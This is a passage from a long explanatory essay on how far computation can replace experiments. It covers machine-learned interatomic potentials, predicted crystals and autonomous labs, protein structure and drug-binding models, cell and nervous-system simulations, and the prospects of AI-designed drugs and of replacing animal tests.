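The results in the last two rows depend on changes in the electrons that barely show in the positions of the atoms. The network receives only the total charge and spin, and has to infer where in the molecule an extra electron will go. Levine and colleagues found that larger networks reduced the spin errors by only about a quarter, and concluded that better designs were also needed.

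Long-range interactions cause errors for a similar reason. Many potentials pass information only between atoms within about 6 ångströms of each other, roughly the length of four carbon bonds. Information can travel further through a chain of neighbouring atoms, but not across an empty gap wider than that limit. Yet two oppositely charged molecules 10 ångströms apart in a vacuum still attract each other with an energy of about 33 kilocalories per mole. One small network had an average error of 0.56 for molecules within range of each other and 9.7 for those further apart. UMA-S-1.2 reduced the long-range error to 0.74, so this fault, at least, seems fixable.

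Levine and colleagues also kept whole classes of structures out of the training data. UMA-S-1.2 had an average error of 1.07 kilocalories per mole for new chemical formulas, 1.82 for proteins containing metals, 2.20 for new reactions and 2.78 for metal compounds taken from experimental crystal structures. The error grows for unfamiliar structures, but only moderately. *Benchmarking Compositional Generalisation for Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026) introduced a stricter test, in which the potentials must reproduce whole simulations of molecules unlike those in their training data.

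These errors are all measured against DFT, which has errors of its own. OMol25 was calculated with the hybrid formula that scored 3.2 in the comparison with Skala. In predicting the shapes of molecules, the network now adds so little error that improving DFT would help more than improving the network. Luise and colleagues suggest using Skala to produce better training data for the next generation of potentials.

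### Millions of predicted crystals

In 2023 Google DeepMind announced that its GNoME system had predicted 2.2 million new crystal structures. GNoME made candidates by swapping elements in known crystals and by trying random arrangements of atoms. A neural network estimated their energies, density functional theory (DFT) calculations checked the promising ones, and the results became new training data. By the end, the network's energies differed from the DFT values by an average of about 0.25 kilocalories per mole of atoms.

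GNoME looked for stable crystals, meaning those for which no other known compound, or mixture of compounds, with the same atoms has a lower energy. For example, if a crystal of magnesium, nickel and oxygen has a calculated energy half a kilocalorie lower than a mixture of magnesium oxide and nickel oxide, the calculation predicts that it will not break down into that mixture. If somebody later finds a third arrangement with an even lower energy, the crystal no longer counts as stable. The 2.2 million structures were stable compared with what was known before the project, and about 380,000 of them remained stable when GNoME's own discoveries were included in the comparison.

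At publication, other researchers had independently made 736 of the predicted structures. These count as successes because the predictions did not depend on those experiments. They do not give a success rate, because hardly anyone had tried to make the rest and failed attempts are rarely published. The 736 are also likely to be easier to make than average, since chemists had already made them. In 2024 the chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined the published list and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful. Many of the listed compounds contained rare radioactive elements.

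The gap between prediction and synthesis has not closed since. The review *From prediction to realization* counts millions of predicted stable structures, of which chemists had made only several hundred. Most of the others may well be possible to make, but nobody can tell which ones, so the predictions save fewer experiments than their number suggests.

### Order and disorder

Work at the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, seemed to show that machines could test such predictions quickly. Its robots mixed powders, heated them and took X-ray patterns of the products, while software chose the recipes and interpreted the patterns. In 2023 its developers reported that it had made 41 of 58 targeted new materials in 17 days.

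Chemists soon disputed the result. In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) used the work to illustrate common mistakes in the search for materials. They counted 43 claimed successes and concluded that two thirds were probably known, disordered versions of the ordered compounds that the A-Lab had set out to make.

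In an ordered crystal, each kind of atom has its own places. If magnesium and nickel alternate regularly, for example, a calculation needs only one small repeating unit. In a disordered crystal, the two metals occupy the same places at random. The X-ray patterns differ mainly in that ordered crystals produce extra peaks. Those peaks can be weak, and software set up to identify ordered compounds may report a match even when they are missing.

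DFT tends to favour order because a standard calculation applies to absolute zero. At higher temperatures disorder has an advantage, since there are so many more ways to arrange the atoms. If two metals share their places equally and at random, this lowers the free energy by

$$RT\ln 2$$

for each mole of places. That is 0.4 kilocalories at room temperature and 1.75 at 1,000 °C, a typical furnace temperature. Suppose order saves 1 kilocalorie. The calculation then predicts an ordered crystal, but the furnace produces a disordered one. In this simple estimate, order becomes favourable again below about 450 °C, when the atoms may already be moving too slowly to sort themselves out.

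Gerbrand Ceder, one of the A-Lab's leaders, replied that the project had aimed to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve, and accepted that a person could analyse the X-ray patterns better. That is a fair defence of the robots, which did make something in most cases. It does not support the claim that the lab discovered new materials, because known materials misidentified as new do not count as discoveries.

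Disorder also changes a material's properties. Großmann and colleagues calculated that ideal copper sulphide has no band gap, while experiments on real samples give 1.1 to 1.2 eV. Earlier calculations had shown that shifting the atoms slightly from their ideal positions opens a narrow gap. Real samples are also disordered and missing some copper, so a more accurate calculation for a perfect crystal would still not describe them.

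The same difficulty arose with Microsoft's MatterGen, a neural network that generates crystals with a requested property. Its developers asked for a material with a bulk modulus of 200 gigapascals, meaning it should be very hard to compress. They had one of the suggestions synthesised, an oxide of tantalum and chromium, and measured its bulk modulus at 169 gigapascals. An error of less than 20 per cent is encouraging, but the test covered only one property of one material. The two metals were also partly disordered in the crystal, and the chemist Mikkel Juelsholt argued in 2025 that the compound had been known since 1972 and was in MatterGen's training data.

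More computation should help with predicting disorder in crystals. If two metals equally share 20 places in a crystal, there are 184,756 ways to arrange them. Running DFT on every arrangement would take far too long, but a learned potential can estimate their energies quickly, so researchers need to run DFT only on the important ones. They can then predict the temperature at which the crystal becomes disordered, provided they consider the possibility of disorder.

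### From a structure to a product

Knowing that a structure is stable does not show how to make it. When a chemist heats a mixture of powders, the compound that forms fastest can use up most of the energy available to drive the reaction and leave the mixture stuck before it reaches the intended product. A material can also last without being the most stable form. Diamond has a slightly higher energy than graphite at normal pressure, but it lasts because its atoms cannot easily rearrange. To predict a synthesis, a chemist needs to know the energy barriers between many possible intermediates, and an error in one barrier can change which intermediate is predicted to form.

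Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* that a DFT calculation takes hours and measures stability only indirectly, while an attempt at synthesis can take months and the result still needs interpreting. They also argue that AI systems lack the knowledge that would help most, because chemists seldom publish failures. Researchers working on solid battery electrolytes, for example, learn which published recipes tend to produce unwanted compounds and which candidates several groups have quietly abandoned.

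In 2016 Raccuglia and colleagues trained a machine-learning model on unpublished failed attempts, and it chose conditions for making new vanadium selenites better than experienced chemists did. Chemists can therefore record the knowledge missing from published papers, and models can learn from it. But that knowledge came from physical experiments, so it makes later trials more efficient without removing the need for the earlier ones.

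Chemists who have made a gram of a material must also work out how to make a tonne. A reaction vessel that is ten times wider, taller and deeper has a thousand times the volume but only a hundred times the surface area. Each kilogram has a tenth as much surface to lose heat through, so a reaction that was safe in a flask may overheat. Engineers can simulate this well if they know how fast the reaction releases heat. They find it harder to predict how a cheaper, less pure ingredient will behave, or whether a brittle sheet will crack on a production line.

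High-temperature superconductors show how long it can take to turn a newly discovered material into a usable product. In 1987 physicists discovered a ceramic that conducts electricity without resistance above the temperature of liquid nitrogen. The discovery did not require a prediction, and the ceramic was simple to make. But it consists of many small grains, and current passes poorly between grains that point in different directions. Manufacturers took about 20 years to produce long tapes in which the grains line up. Perfect DFT calculations in 1987 would not have removed this problem, though good simulations of how the grains grow might have shortened the search for a solution.

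MatterGen can suggest materials with a requested property, but Bisht and colleagues note that battery researchers still have to decide whether to prioritise conductivity, stability next to the electrodes or ease of manufacture. An electrolyte with excellent calculated conductivity is useless if it reacts with lithium or absorbs water from the air.

### The case of LK-99

In July 2023, researchers in South Korea claimed that LK-99 was a superconductor at room temperature and normal pressure. LK-99 is a compound of lead, phosphorus and oxygen in which copper replaces some of the lead. Just over a week later, the physicist Sinéad Griffin published DFT calculations in which some of the material's electrons had nearly the same energy, a feature of several known superconductors. Griffin did not claim that LK-99 was a superconductor, but many people online took the result as support for the South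 Korean claim.

The calculation assumed that the copper occupied particular places in an ordered crystal. Meanwhile, laboratories around the world tried to make the material, and within weeks researchers at a Max Planck Institute in Stuttgart had grown pure crystals, which were transparent and had a resistance of millions of ohms. The original samples contained copper sulphide, whose structure changes at about 104 °C, and that change explained the sudden drop in resistance that had looked like superconductivity.

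## How much of a living system can be simulated?

The atoms in a cell obey the same equations as those in a ceramic, so in principle a chemist's methods could predict what the cell does. In practice, the calculation may take too long, need numbers nobody has measured, or leave out processes nobody has discovered. Which problem matters most depends on whether the simulation is of one protein, a cell or an animal.

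### The shapes of proteins

Proteins carry out most of a cell's functions. Each is a chain of amino acids, usually a few hundred long, and what it does depends on the shape it folds into. Biologists typically measure that shape by growing a crystal of the protein and scattering X-rays off it, which can take months or years. By 2020 they had measured about 170,000 structures but knew the amino-acid sequences of some 200 million proteins.

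DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 filled much of this gap. In a blind competition in 2020, its median error along protein backbones was about 1 ångström, less than the width of a carbon atom. DeepMind has since published predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins.

AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape by comparing versions of the protein from many species, not by simulating how it folds. Suppose the 30th and 90th amino acids in a chain end up side by side in a cramped part of the folded protein. Each is bulky in half the species and small in the rest. If the two varied independently, both would be bulky in about a quarter of the species. But two bulky ones do not fit, so nearly every species has one of each. A program can find this correlation without any information about the protein's shape, and the correlation suggests that the two amino acids touch.

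AlphaFold's neural network keeps a table with an entry for every pair of amino acids and revises it repeatedly. The entries have to be geometrically consistent. If amino acid A is 5 ångströms from B and B is 5 from C, A and C cannot be 12 apart. The last part of the network turns the table into the positions of the atoms. DeepMind trained the network on the measured structures, from which it learned how patterns in the sequences translate into shapes.

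AlphaFold therefore replaced many new experiments by learning from two large sets of existing data, measured protein structures and protein sequences. Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, credit the sequences for AlphaFold's success on difficult proteins that have no relative of known structure. It does worse on "orphan" proteins, which lack this evolutionary record. For most proteins, plentiful data made it unnecessary to simulate folding, which would usually take far too much computation because many proteins need milliseconds or longer to fold and each simulation step covers about a femtosecond.

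### Where a drug binds

Most medicines work by binding to a protein, so drug designers want to know where on the protein a molecule will bind and how tightly. The older method, docking, usually holds the protein rigid, tries many positions for the molecule and scores each with approximate physics. Newer co-folding models, such as AlphaFold 3, Chai-1 and Boltz-2, predict the protein's shape and the molecule's position together. Researchers usually count a predicted position as correct if the molecule's atoms are, on average, within about 2 ångströms of their measured positions.

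Early learned models often broke basic rules of chemistry. *PoseBusters* (2023) found that AI docking methods placed molecules in physically impossible positions and did badly on unfamiliar proteins. The impossible positions have proved fairly easy to fix. When Škrinjar and colleagues checked four co-folding models, 23 per cent of the predictions put the molecule too close to the protein, but a version of Boltz that applies physical rules while generating a structure avoided most such errors.

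The four models succeeded less often the less a structure resembled their training data. Škrinjar and colleagues found this with a test called Runs N' Poses, built from 2,600 structures that biologists released after the training data ended. They scored each structure by how closely the molecule's position and the surrounding pocket matched the nearest training example. AlphaFold 3 got only about 23 per cent right in the least similar group, according to Dubach. Boltz-2 had learned from over 25,000 additional entries in the public database of structures but did not discernibly improve on its predecessor with unfamiliar cases.

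When Škrinjar and colleagues gave a docking program the protein in the exact shape it has with the molecule attached, the program did about equally well on familiar and unfamiliar structures, so the unfamiliar ones were not physically harder. Drug designers rarely have that shape in advance, so docking is not a ready replacement. But the result suggests that the models fail because of what they learned. A plausible reason is that a new drug has not evolved alongside the protein, so comparing species gives no clue to where it will bind.

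Copying from related molecules can also explain some of the models' successes. In a blind challenge on an antiviral target, several co-folding entries placed more than 80 per cent of molecules correctly. *Evaluation of Physics-Based Pose Prediction and the Role of Receptor Flexibility* reports that a later baseline reached around 70 per cent by fitting each new molecule onto the known position of a related one.

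The models did better in a larger test in October 2026. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* (Kim, Correy and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 489 unpublished structures of molecules bound to Mac1, a coronavirus protein. AlphaFold 3 and Chai-1 each placed about 70 per cent of the molecules correctly, compared with 53 per cent for Boltz-2 and 40 per cent for docking. Accuracy hardly depended on a molecule's chemical similarity to earlier Mac1 molecules.

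This may not contradict Runs N' Poses. Škrinjar and colleagues had warned that chemically different molecules can sit in a pocket in nearly the same way, and public databases already held up to 326 molecules from the Mac1 project. The models also had trouble when the protein changed shape. A loop of Mac1 swings open by about 8 ångströms in 20 of the structures, and AlphaFold 3 failed to predict this in all 20. Still, a company with a few hundred structures of its target would benefit greatly from a model that places most of the next molecules correctly.

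Newer systems do better on unfamiliar cases. Isomorphic Labs (2026) reported that its drug design engine was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on the hardest part of Runs N' Poses, and Dubach gives its success rate as 50 per cent. The engine also predicted how tightly molecules bind more accurately than the best physics-based simulations, which take far longer. Genesis' *Zero-shot Pearl System Surpasses All Cofolding Models on OpenBind* (2026) describes a test on 802 structures of a viral protein whose binding site has to change shape before anything fits. Docking into the empty protein succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time. Pearl's top prediction was correct for 55 per cent of the molecules, and at least one of its top 25 was correct for 78 per cent.

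The structures in that test came from OpenBind, a British-led project to produce measurements for training AI. Its first release contained images of 699 compounds on the viral protein and binding strengths for 601 of them, which made it one of the largest public datasets for a single target. The University of Oxford's *OpenBind releases first open dataset and AI model for drug discovery* (2026) attributes AI's limited effect on predicting drug binding largely to the shortage of such data. The results since 2023 mostly support that explanation, though the gains of Pearl and Isomorphic's system suggest that better methods can get more out of existing measurements.

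### Proteins in motion

A predicted structure is static, while real proteins flex, open and close. Molecular dynamics can simulate these movements, but it advances in femtosecond steps, so most slow movements take too long to simulate. Simulations of atoms and molecules take up more than 20 per cent of the workload of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, according to the Simons Foundation's *Mathematicians Unleash Multifold Speed Boost for Supercomputer Simulations of Molecules* (2026).

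Learned models can skip most of the time steps in a molecular simulation. Developers take pairs of snapshots from ordinary simulations, for example 50 nanoseconds apart, and train a network to generate a likely second snapshot from the first. The network's output then becomes its next input. *Transferable Generative Models Bridge Femtosecond to Nanosecond Time-Step Molecular Dynamics* (2025) did this for small molecules and short protein fragments. *BioEmu2* (Gastegger, Foster and colleagues, November 2026) extended the approach to whole proteins together with DNA, RNA and drugs.

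One of their examples was adenylate kinase, an enzyme with two flaps that close over the molecules it works on. They ran 50 simulations with those molecules nearby, and the enzyme closed within 50 microseconds in about 40 per cent of them. It never closed when the molecules were absent. They also simulated a floppy protein fragment that folds as it binds to a partner. It bound in 78 per cent of 500 runs, usually after settling in a slightly wrong position. These runs added up to more than three seconds of simulated time, which would take over 400 years at twenty microseconds a morning, the rate in the Anton 3 paper's title.

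BioEmu2's results are approximate. It found about half of the states that molecular dynamics finds for proteins and protein complexes. For those, the typical energy error was 0.7 to 1.2 kilocalories per mole, so the share of time a protein spends in a given state could be wrong by a factor of about 3 to 7. Its simulated proteins sometimes move too fast, and Gastegger and colleagues have not yet established that it gets the speed of slow folding and binding right. *SupraTITO* (2026) warns that one long learned step may not give the same result as many short ones, although BioEmu2 gave similar results for one 100-nanosecond step and 100 one-nanosecond steps.

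All these errors are relative to molecular dynamics, whose forces are approximate, so measurements could improve the model further. The original BioEmu is still more accurate for single proteins, probably because its developers also trained it on measured protein stabilities. The main obstacle to simulating motion used to be the amount of computation required. This is still an obstacle when developers produce training data, but measurements of slow movements are becoming just as important.

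### Building a cell from its parts

A whole-cell model simulates every known process in a cell together. In 2012 Jonathan Karr, Markus Covert and colleagues published the first one for a complete organism, the bacterium *Mycoplasma genitalium*, which has 525 genes. They built it from 28 smaller models of processes such as copying DNA and making proteins. These ran separately for one simulated second at a time, then exchanged results. The team took more than 1,900 measured values from over 900 publications. A run took about ten hours, roughly as long as the real bacterium takes to divide.

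The model predicted with 79 per cent accuracy which genes the bacterium cannot live without. Its errors also helped the team choose what to measure. In 2013 they found mutants that grew at a different rate from their simulated versions, used the model to work out which enzyme speeds were probably wrong, and confirmed the new values in experiments.

Recent work concentrates on JCVI-syn3A, a bacterium with a chemically made genome from which biologists removed nearly everything it could live without. Its genome has 493 genes and is about a tenth the size of *E. coli*'s. Zaida Luthey-Schulten's group at the University of Illinois built a kinetic model of the cell, which tracks the numbers of molecules and the rates of their reactions instead of individual atoms. Microscope images provided the cell's shape and the positions of its ribosomes, which make proteins. A cell may contain only one or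 two copies of a particular RNA molecule, so the program treats reactions involving such scarce molecules as random events and uses ordinary equations for plentiful nutrients. In 2025 the group reported three-dimensional simulations of the entire life cycle, from a newborn cell to its division about 100 minutes later. Each simulation took several days on graphics processors.

Simulating the same cell with molecular dynamics would take far longer. *Compartment‐guided assembly of large‐scale molecular models with Bentopy* describes a model with 7,193 proteins and 34,693 small molecules, in which each bead stands for a few atoms. The model cell has half the real cell's diameter, and so an eighth of its volume, to keep the computation manageable. The beads allow time steps of about 20 femtoseconds, so simulating a 100-minute life would take 3 × 10^17 steps. If each step took a millisecond to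 compute, the simulation would run for over nine million years.

Kinetic models don't need this much computation, but they require someone to know which reactions take place and how fast. *Kinetic Modeling of the Genetic Information Processes in a Minimal Cell* listed the functions of 91 of the cell's 452 protein-coding genes as unclear. According to *Investigation of Genome Biology by Synthetic Genome Engineering*, gene annotations or experiments supported 98 per cent of the enzyme reactions in the cell's metabolic network, but 30 essential genes had no known function. A programmer can include the production of those genes' proteins, but not what the proteins do. Biologists have since suggested functions for all 30 genes, partly from protein structures predicted by AlphaFold. For the simplest known cell, missing knowledge has been at least as serious an obstacle as the amount of computation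 required.

### Virtual cells

A human cell has about 20,000 protein-coding genes, and nobody knows enough of its reactions to simulate the cell from them. Many researchers therefore train neural networks to predict how a cell responds to a change, and call such a network a virtual cell. The training data usually record how active each gene is, which biologists measure by counting the RNA copies a cell makes of it. Developers train the largest networks on data from millions of cells, then adjust them with data from experiments in which researchers turned particular genes up or down.

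Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested seven such models on a line of human leukaemia cells. An earlier experiment had boosted 100 genes one at a time and 124 pairs of genes together. The models learned from all the single boosts and half the pairs, and then had to predict the activity of 1,000 genes for the other pairs. Their main competitor was one line of arithmetic:

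$$\hat{y}_{AB} = y_A + y_B - y_0$$

Here y₀ is the logarithm of a gene's normal activity, and y_A and y_B are the logarithms of its activity after boosting gene A or gene B alone. If boosting A doubles a third gene's activity and boosting B quadruples it, the formula predicts that boosting both will increase that activity eightfold.

All seven models had substantially larger errors than the formula. The formula cannot predict what geneticists call surprises, which are pairs of genes whose joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found 5,035 surprises among 124,000 measurements, or about 4 per cent. The neural networks were no better at finding them than a model that always predicts normal activity.

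The team then tested predictions for single genes that were missing from the training data. No deep-learning model consistently beat a simple linear model, or even the average response to all the other genes. The best predictions came from a linear model trained on similar experiments in a different kind of cell. Training on millions of undisturbed cells helped only a little, so the models apparently needed more examples of interventions. Testing every pair of genes would be expensive, because 20,000 genes form about 200 million pairs.

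Supporters of virtual cells reply that such tests can use the wrong measure. If an alteration affects 20 of 1,000 genes, a prediction of no effect is almost perfect for the other 980, but a drug researcher wants to know about the 20. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues tried to allow for this by also scoring only the genes that changed most, and got the same overall result. They acknowledge that they used just four datasets, all from cancer cells or similar laboratory cell lines.

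Later studies have not settled the matter. *Systema* found that simple averages performed about as well as established models across ten datasets. *In silico biological discovery with large perturbation models* reported that a model combining data from many kinds of intervention experiments predicted better than several earlier networks. In 2026, *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models* tested the related task of predicting how a new group of cells responds to a known stimulus, and reported the result in its title on four more datasets. The review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* notes that the large models do win on the measures used in some recent benchmarks, and concludes that the question is still open.

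Where the simple formula holds, 20,000 experiments on single genes could replace 200 million on pairs. But the exceptions may be the most valuable results, and biologists still need experiments to find them.

### A worm with 302 neurons

Biologists have mapped every connection in the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons in its usual form and 385 in the male. An ordinary computer can simulate a network of that size, but the 2019 review *Novel Technological Advances in Functional Connectomics in C. elegans* concluded that researchers could not predict from the wiring how the system as a whole produces behaviour.

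A wiring diagram shows that one neuron connects to another, but not what happens when the first becomes active. Suppose a touch-sensitive neuron connects to a neuron that makes a worm crawl backwards. The worm retreats from a touch if the signal excites the second neuron, but not if the signal suppresses it, and the diagram is the same in both cases. *Optimal synaptic signaling connectome for locomotory behavior in Caenorhabditis elegans* called this missing information a major obstacle in 2017.

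Modellers fill the gaps in the data with guesses. Some assume that bigger connections are stronger, as *Emergent dynamics in a robotic model based on the Caenorhabditis elegans connectome* describes. Real worm neurons vary a great deal. Most modellers still give every neuron the same properties because nobody has measured the electrical behaviour of most neurons, according to *Systematic generation of biophysically detailed models with generalization capability for non-spiking neurons*.

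Models built this way can still reproduce simple behaviour. In *Learning the dynamics of realistic models of C. elegans nervous system*, researchers used a model with 302 detailed neurons and 6,702 connections. They stimulated the model's neurons involved in crawling and checked whether the right motor neurons became active. This test is fairly weak because many sets of connection strengths could pass it, just as different transmission and recovery rates can fit the same data from early in an epidemic.

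In 2023, Francesco Randi, Andrew Leifer and colleagues at Princeton obtained better measurements by using light to activate neurons one at a time in living worms and recording how the others responded. This gave them data on 23,433 pairs of neurons. The responses differed from what models based on the wiring predicted. Some signals traveled outside the mapped connections, because neurons also release chemicals that drift to distant cells. The measured responses predicted the worm's spontaneous brain activity better than the wiring did.

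In 2024 a Chinese team used recordings of neural activity to tune a model of 136 of the worm's neurons, and connected it to a simulated body with muscles. The simulated worm zigzagged towards food much like a real one. Nobody had measured the strengths of the connections between neurons directly, so the team had to tune them, and the result does not show that the tuned values are right. Missing measurements are the main limit on simulating the worm, and missing knowledge was also part of the problem with the drifting chemicals.

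Simulations of the fruit fly have since been more encouraging, although a fly has over 100,000 neurons. Researchers trained a neural network to recognise from microscope images which chemical each fly neuron releases. This chemical largely determines whether the neuron excites or suppresses its neighbours. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues combined this information with the fly's wiring and gave every neuron the same simple electrical behaviour. Their simulation correctly predicted many of the neurons that respond to sugar and make the fly extend its mouthparts to feed. However, the model leaves out hormones and other slow chemical signals, so it cannot simulate hunger, which makes a real fly respond more strongly to sugar.

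## Can computed trials replace testing medicines in animals and people?

A drug can bind to its target as its designers intended and still fail to help the patient, because the target may matter less to the disease than they thought. Companies find this out by giving the drug to animals and then to people. A simulation would have to represent much more than one protein to predict whether the drug will help.

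### How companies test a medicine

Researchers first give a candidate drug to animals, usually rodents and a second species such as dogs or monkeys, to look for harm and choose a starting dose for people. Human trials then normally have three phases, which AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026) summarises from descriptions by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Phase I tests safety and dose in 20 to 100 people over several months. Phase II gives the drug to up to several hundred patients, for up to two years, to see whether it seems to work. Phase III compares it with the alternative in 300 to 3,000 patients and takes one to four years.

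Most drugs fail somewhere along the way. Chancellor (2024), in *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?*, gives these rates for 2014 to 2023:

| Stage | Share that succeed |
|---|---|
| Phase I | 47.3% |
| Phase II | 28.0% |
| Phase III | 55.0% |
| Regulator's review | 91.8% |
| All four | 6.7% |

The overall success rate was 10.4 per cent in a 2014 analysis. Part of the fall is deliberate, because companies now look for early signs of benefit in Phase I and drop weak drugs there. But success rates in Phases II and III have fallen too. The overall rate also varies by disease, from 19.1 per cent for blood disorders to 4.5 per cent for respiratory ones.

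Other estimates of the overall success rate are higher. Chancellor counts each pairing of a drug with a disease separately, so a drug tried against three cancers counts three times. Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies*, argue that the usual method of multiplying the phases' success rates together is biased. They compared the number of drugs that leading companies put into Phase I with the number approved, and found an average success rate of 14.3 per cent. By any of these estimates, more than four out of five drugs that enter human trials fail.

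### Better tests or more candidates?

Between 1950 and 2010, the cost of developing a new drug rose nearly a hundredfold after inflation, even though candidates became far cheaper to make and test. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) proposed that the tests had become worse at identifying good drugs. The paper focused on predictive validity, which is how well a test or model's results correlate with the outcome that matters, such as benefit to patients.

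Suppose a company picks whichever candidate scores highest on a test. If scores and true benefits both follow a bell curve, the expected benefit of the winner, in standard deviations above the average candidate, is

$$\rho \times m_n$$

Here ρ is the correlation between the test and the true benefit, and m_n is the average highest score among n candidates. This average is 2.51 for 100 candidates and 3.85 for 10,000.

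| Candidates tested | Correlation with true benefit | Expected benefit of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| 10,000 | 0.3 | 1.16 |

The better test gives a better result with a hundredth as many candidates. The company would need to run about 40,000 candidates through the worse test to match it. If only candidates in the true top 1 per cent make successful drugs, the two searches in the table each have about an 11 per cent chance of picking one. Scannell and Bosley found similar trade-offs in a more general model. Over much of the range they examined, raising the correlation by 0.1 improved the odds of choosing a successful drug more than testing ten times as many candidates did.

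Scannell, Bosley and colleagues, in *Predictive validity in drug discovery*, report that researchers looking for antibiotics around 1930 had more success testing a few hundred compounds in living animals than companies had around 2000 testing some ten million against isolated bacterial targets. They also suggest that poor tests stay in use because good ones lead to effective drugs, which leave little to look for. This happened with good models of stomach acid, while laboratory cancer cells that predict badly have been used for decades. The idea that poor tests explain the rising cost of developing drugs is still a hypothesis, since new drugs also have to compete with a growing number of good older ones.

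The same arithmetic limits the gains from better binding models. Suppose a program's predictions correlate at 0.9 with how tightly molecules bind, and tight binding correlates at 0.3 with benefit to patients. If the predictions carry no other information about benefit, they correlate with it at 0.9 × 0.3, or 0.27. A perfect program would raise that only to 0.30.

Hardly anyone knows these correlations. Companies try in people only the candidates that pass earlier tests, so they never learn which rejected ones would have worked. Scannell and colleagues add that it would take hundreds of candidates to tell a correlation of 0.5 from one of 0.7 with confidence, although the difference could be worth hundreds of millions of dollars for each drug that enters Phase I.

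### Replacing animals

To replace an animal test, a simulation only has to predict effects in people at least as well as the test does, and animal tests can predict these poorly. In 2006, six healthy volunteers in London received the antibody TGN1412 at one five-hundredth of a dose that had seemed safe in animals. All six suffered organ failure but survived. The antibody activated a type of immune cell through a protein that the same cells in the test monkeys lack.

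Simulation already predicts one important kind of harm well. Some drugs block the channels that carry charged atoms in and out of heart cells, which can cause a fatal disturbance of the heartbeat. Researchers can measure in laboratory cells how strongly a drug blocks each channel, then calculate the effect on a varied population of simulated human heart cells. In 2017 Elisa Passini and colleagues tested this method on 62 drugs whose risks doctors already knew. The simulation classified 89 per cent correctly, compared with up to 75 per cent for tests on rabbits. It still needed the measurements from cells. Other kinds of harm, such as liver damage, can involve many more processes, including immune reactions.

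The FDA accepted a simulation in place of animal tests as early as 2008. Researchers at the universities of Virginia and Padua had built 300 virtual patients with type 1 diabetes, on which developers could test the software that controls insulin pumps. It helped that physiologists had measured for decades how insulin and meals affect blood sugar, and that a pump corrects small errors as new readings arrive. Developers still had to test the pumps on people afterwards.

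In 2022 Congress removed the requirement for animal tests before human trials and named computer models among the alternatives. In April 2025 the FDA published a plan to make animal safety studies the exception within three to five years, beginning with antibodies. Many antibodies bind only to the human form of their target, so animal tests can be particularly poor at predicting their effects in people. In December 2025 the agency proposed letting developers of some antibodies shorten or skip the usual six-month safety studies in monkeys.

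Supporters of these alternatives often point to how many drugs fail in people after passing animal tests. *Need for NAMs*, a 2026 review named after the "new approach methodologies" that would replace animals, collects failure rates from 25 publications dating back to 1963. The rates are a good reason to doubt animal tests, but they aren't evidence that the alternatives would have caught the same failures. Testing that requires comparing both methods with results in people, as Passini and colleagues did.

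### Drugs designed with AI

In 2024, Jayatunga and colleagues published the first large count of AI drugs in human trials. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* reports that they reviewed the projects of more than 100 AI-focused companies and found 75 drugs that had entered trials since 2015. Of the 24 with Phase I results, 21 had succeeded, well above the industry average. Of the 10 with Phase II results, 4 had succeeded, which is about the usual rate, though with so few drugs the true rate could be anywhere from about 12 to 74 per cent.

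Newer figures are similar. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, reports that AI-enabled drugs at small companies had a 75 per cent success rate in Phase I over the latest three years, substantially higher than that of comparable drugs. They did no better in Phase II, and too few had finished Phase III to judge.

*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* favours the explanation that Phase I mostly tests properties of the molecule, such as how the body absorbs it and whether it is toxic. AI has become good at designing for these properties. Phase II tests whether acting on the target helps patients, which depends on the biology of the disease. But *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites an objection from Bender and colleagues that most AI projects have used well-known targets and familiar chemistry, where safety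 problems are less likely anyway. The Phase I advantage may therefore come more from cautious choices of target and chemistry than from better design.

If the advantage is real, it matters even without any improvement in Phase II. Replacing Chancellor's 47.3 per cent success rate for Phase I with 75 per cent would raise the overall success rate from 6.7 to 10.6 per cent, but it would not shorten any of the trials.

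The most closely watched AI drug is Insilico Medicine's rentosertib, for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs that typically kills within two to four years of diagnosis. The company's software picked the drug's target, a protein called TNIK, and designed the molecule. *Redefining drug discovery* describes a Phase IIa trial with 71 patients at 21 sites in China, in which patients tolerated the drug well and higher doses seemed to work better. The trial, published in 2025, randomly assigned patients to a placebo or one of three dosing schedules for 12 weeks. Patients on the most effective schedule, 60 milligrams once a day, could breathe out 98.4 millilitres more air at the end than at the start. Those on placebo could breathe out 20.3 millilitres less, a figure that IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026) also gives.

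This is promising, but each group had only 17 or 18 patients, and the margins of error for the two results overlap. In July 2026 Insilico registered a Phase III trial with 320 patients. According to PharmaVoice, the patients will receive treatment for 52 weeks.

Results for other AI drugs are mixed. Recursion dropped its lead drug in 2025 when early signs of benefit did not last. Another of its drugs, for a disease that causes many precancerous growths in the bowel, reduced them by a median of 43 per cent over three months. PharmaVoice also reports that Verge Genomics' drug for the nerve disease ALS got no further than Phase I. An antibody engineered with AI by Generate:Biomedicines started Phase III in December 2025.

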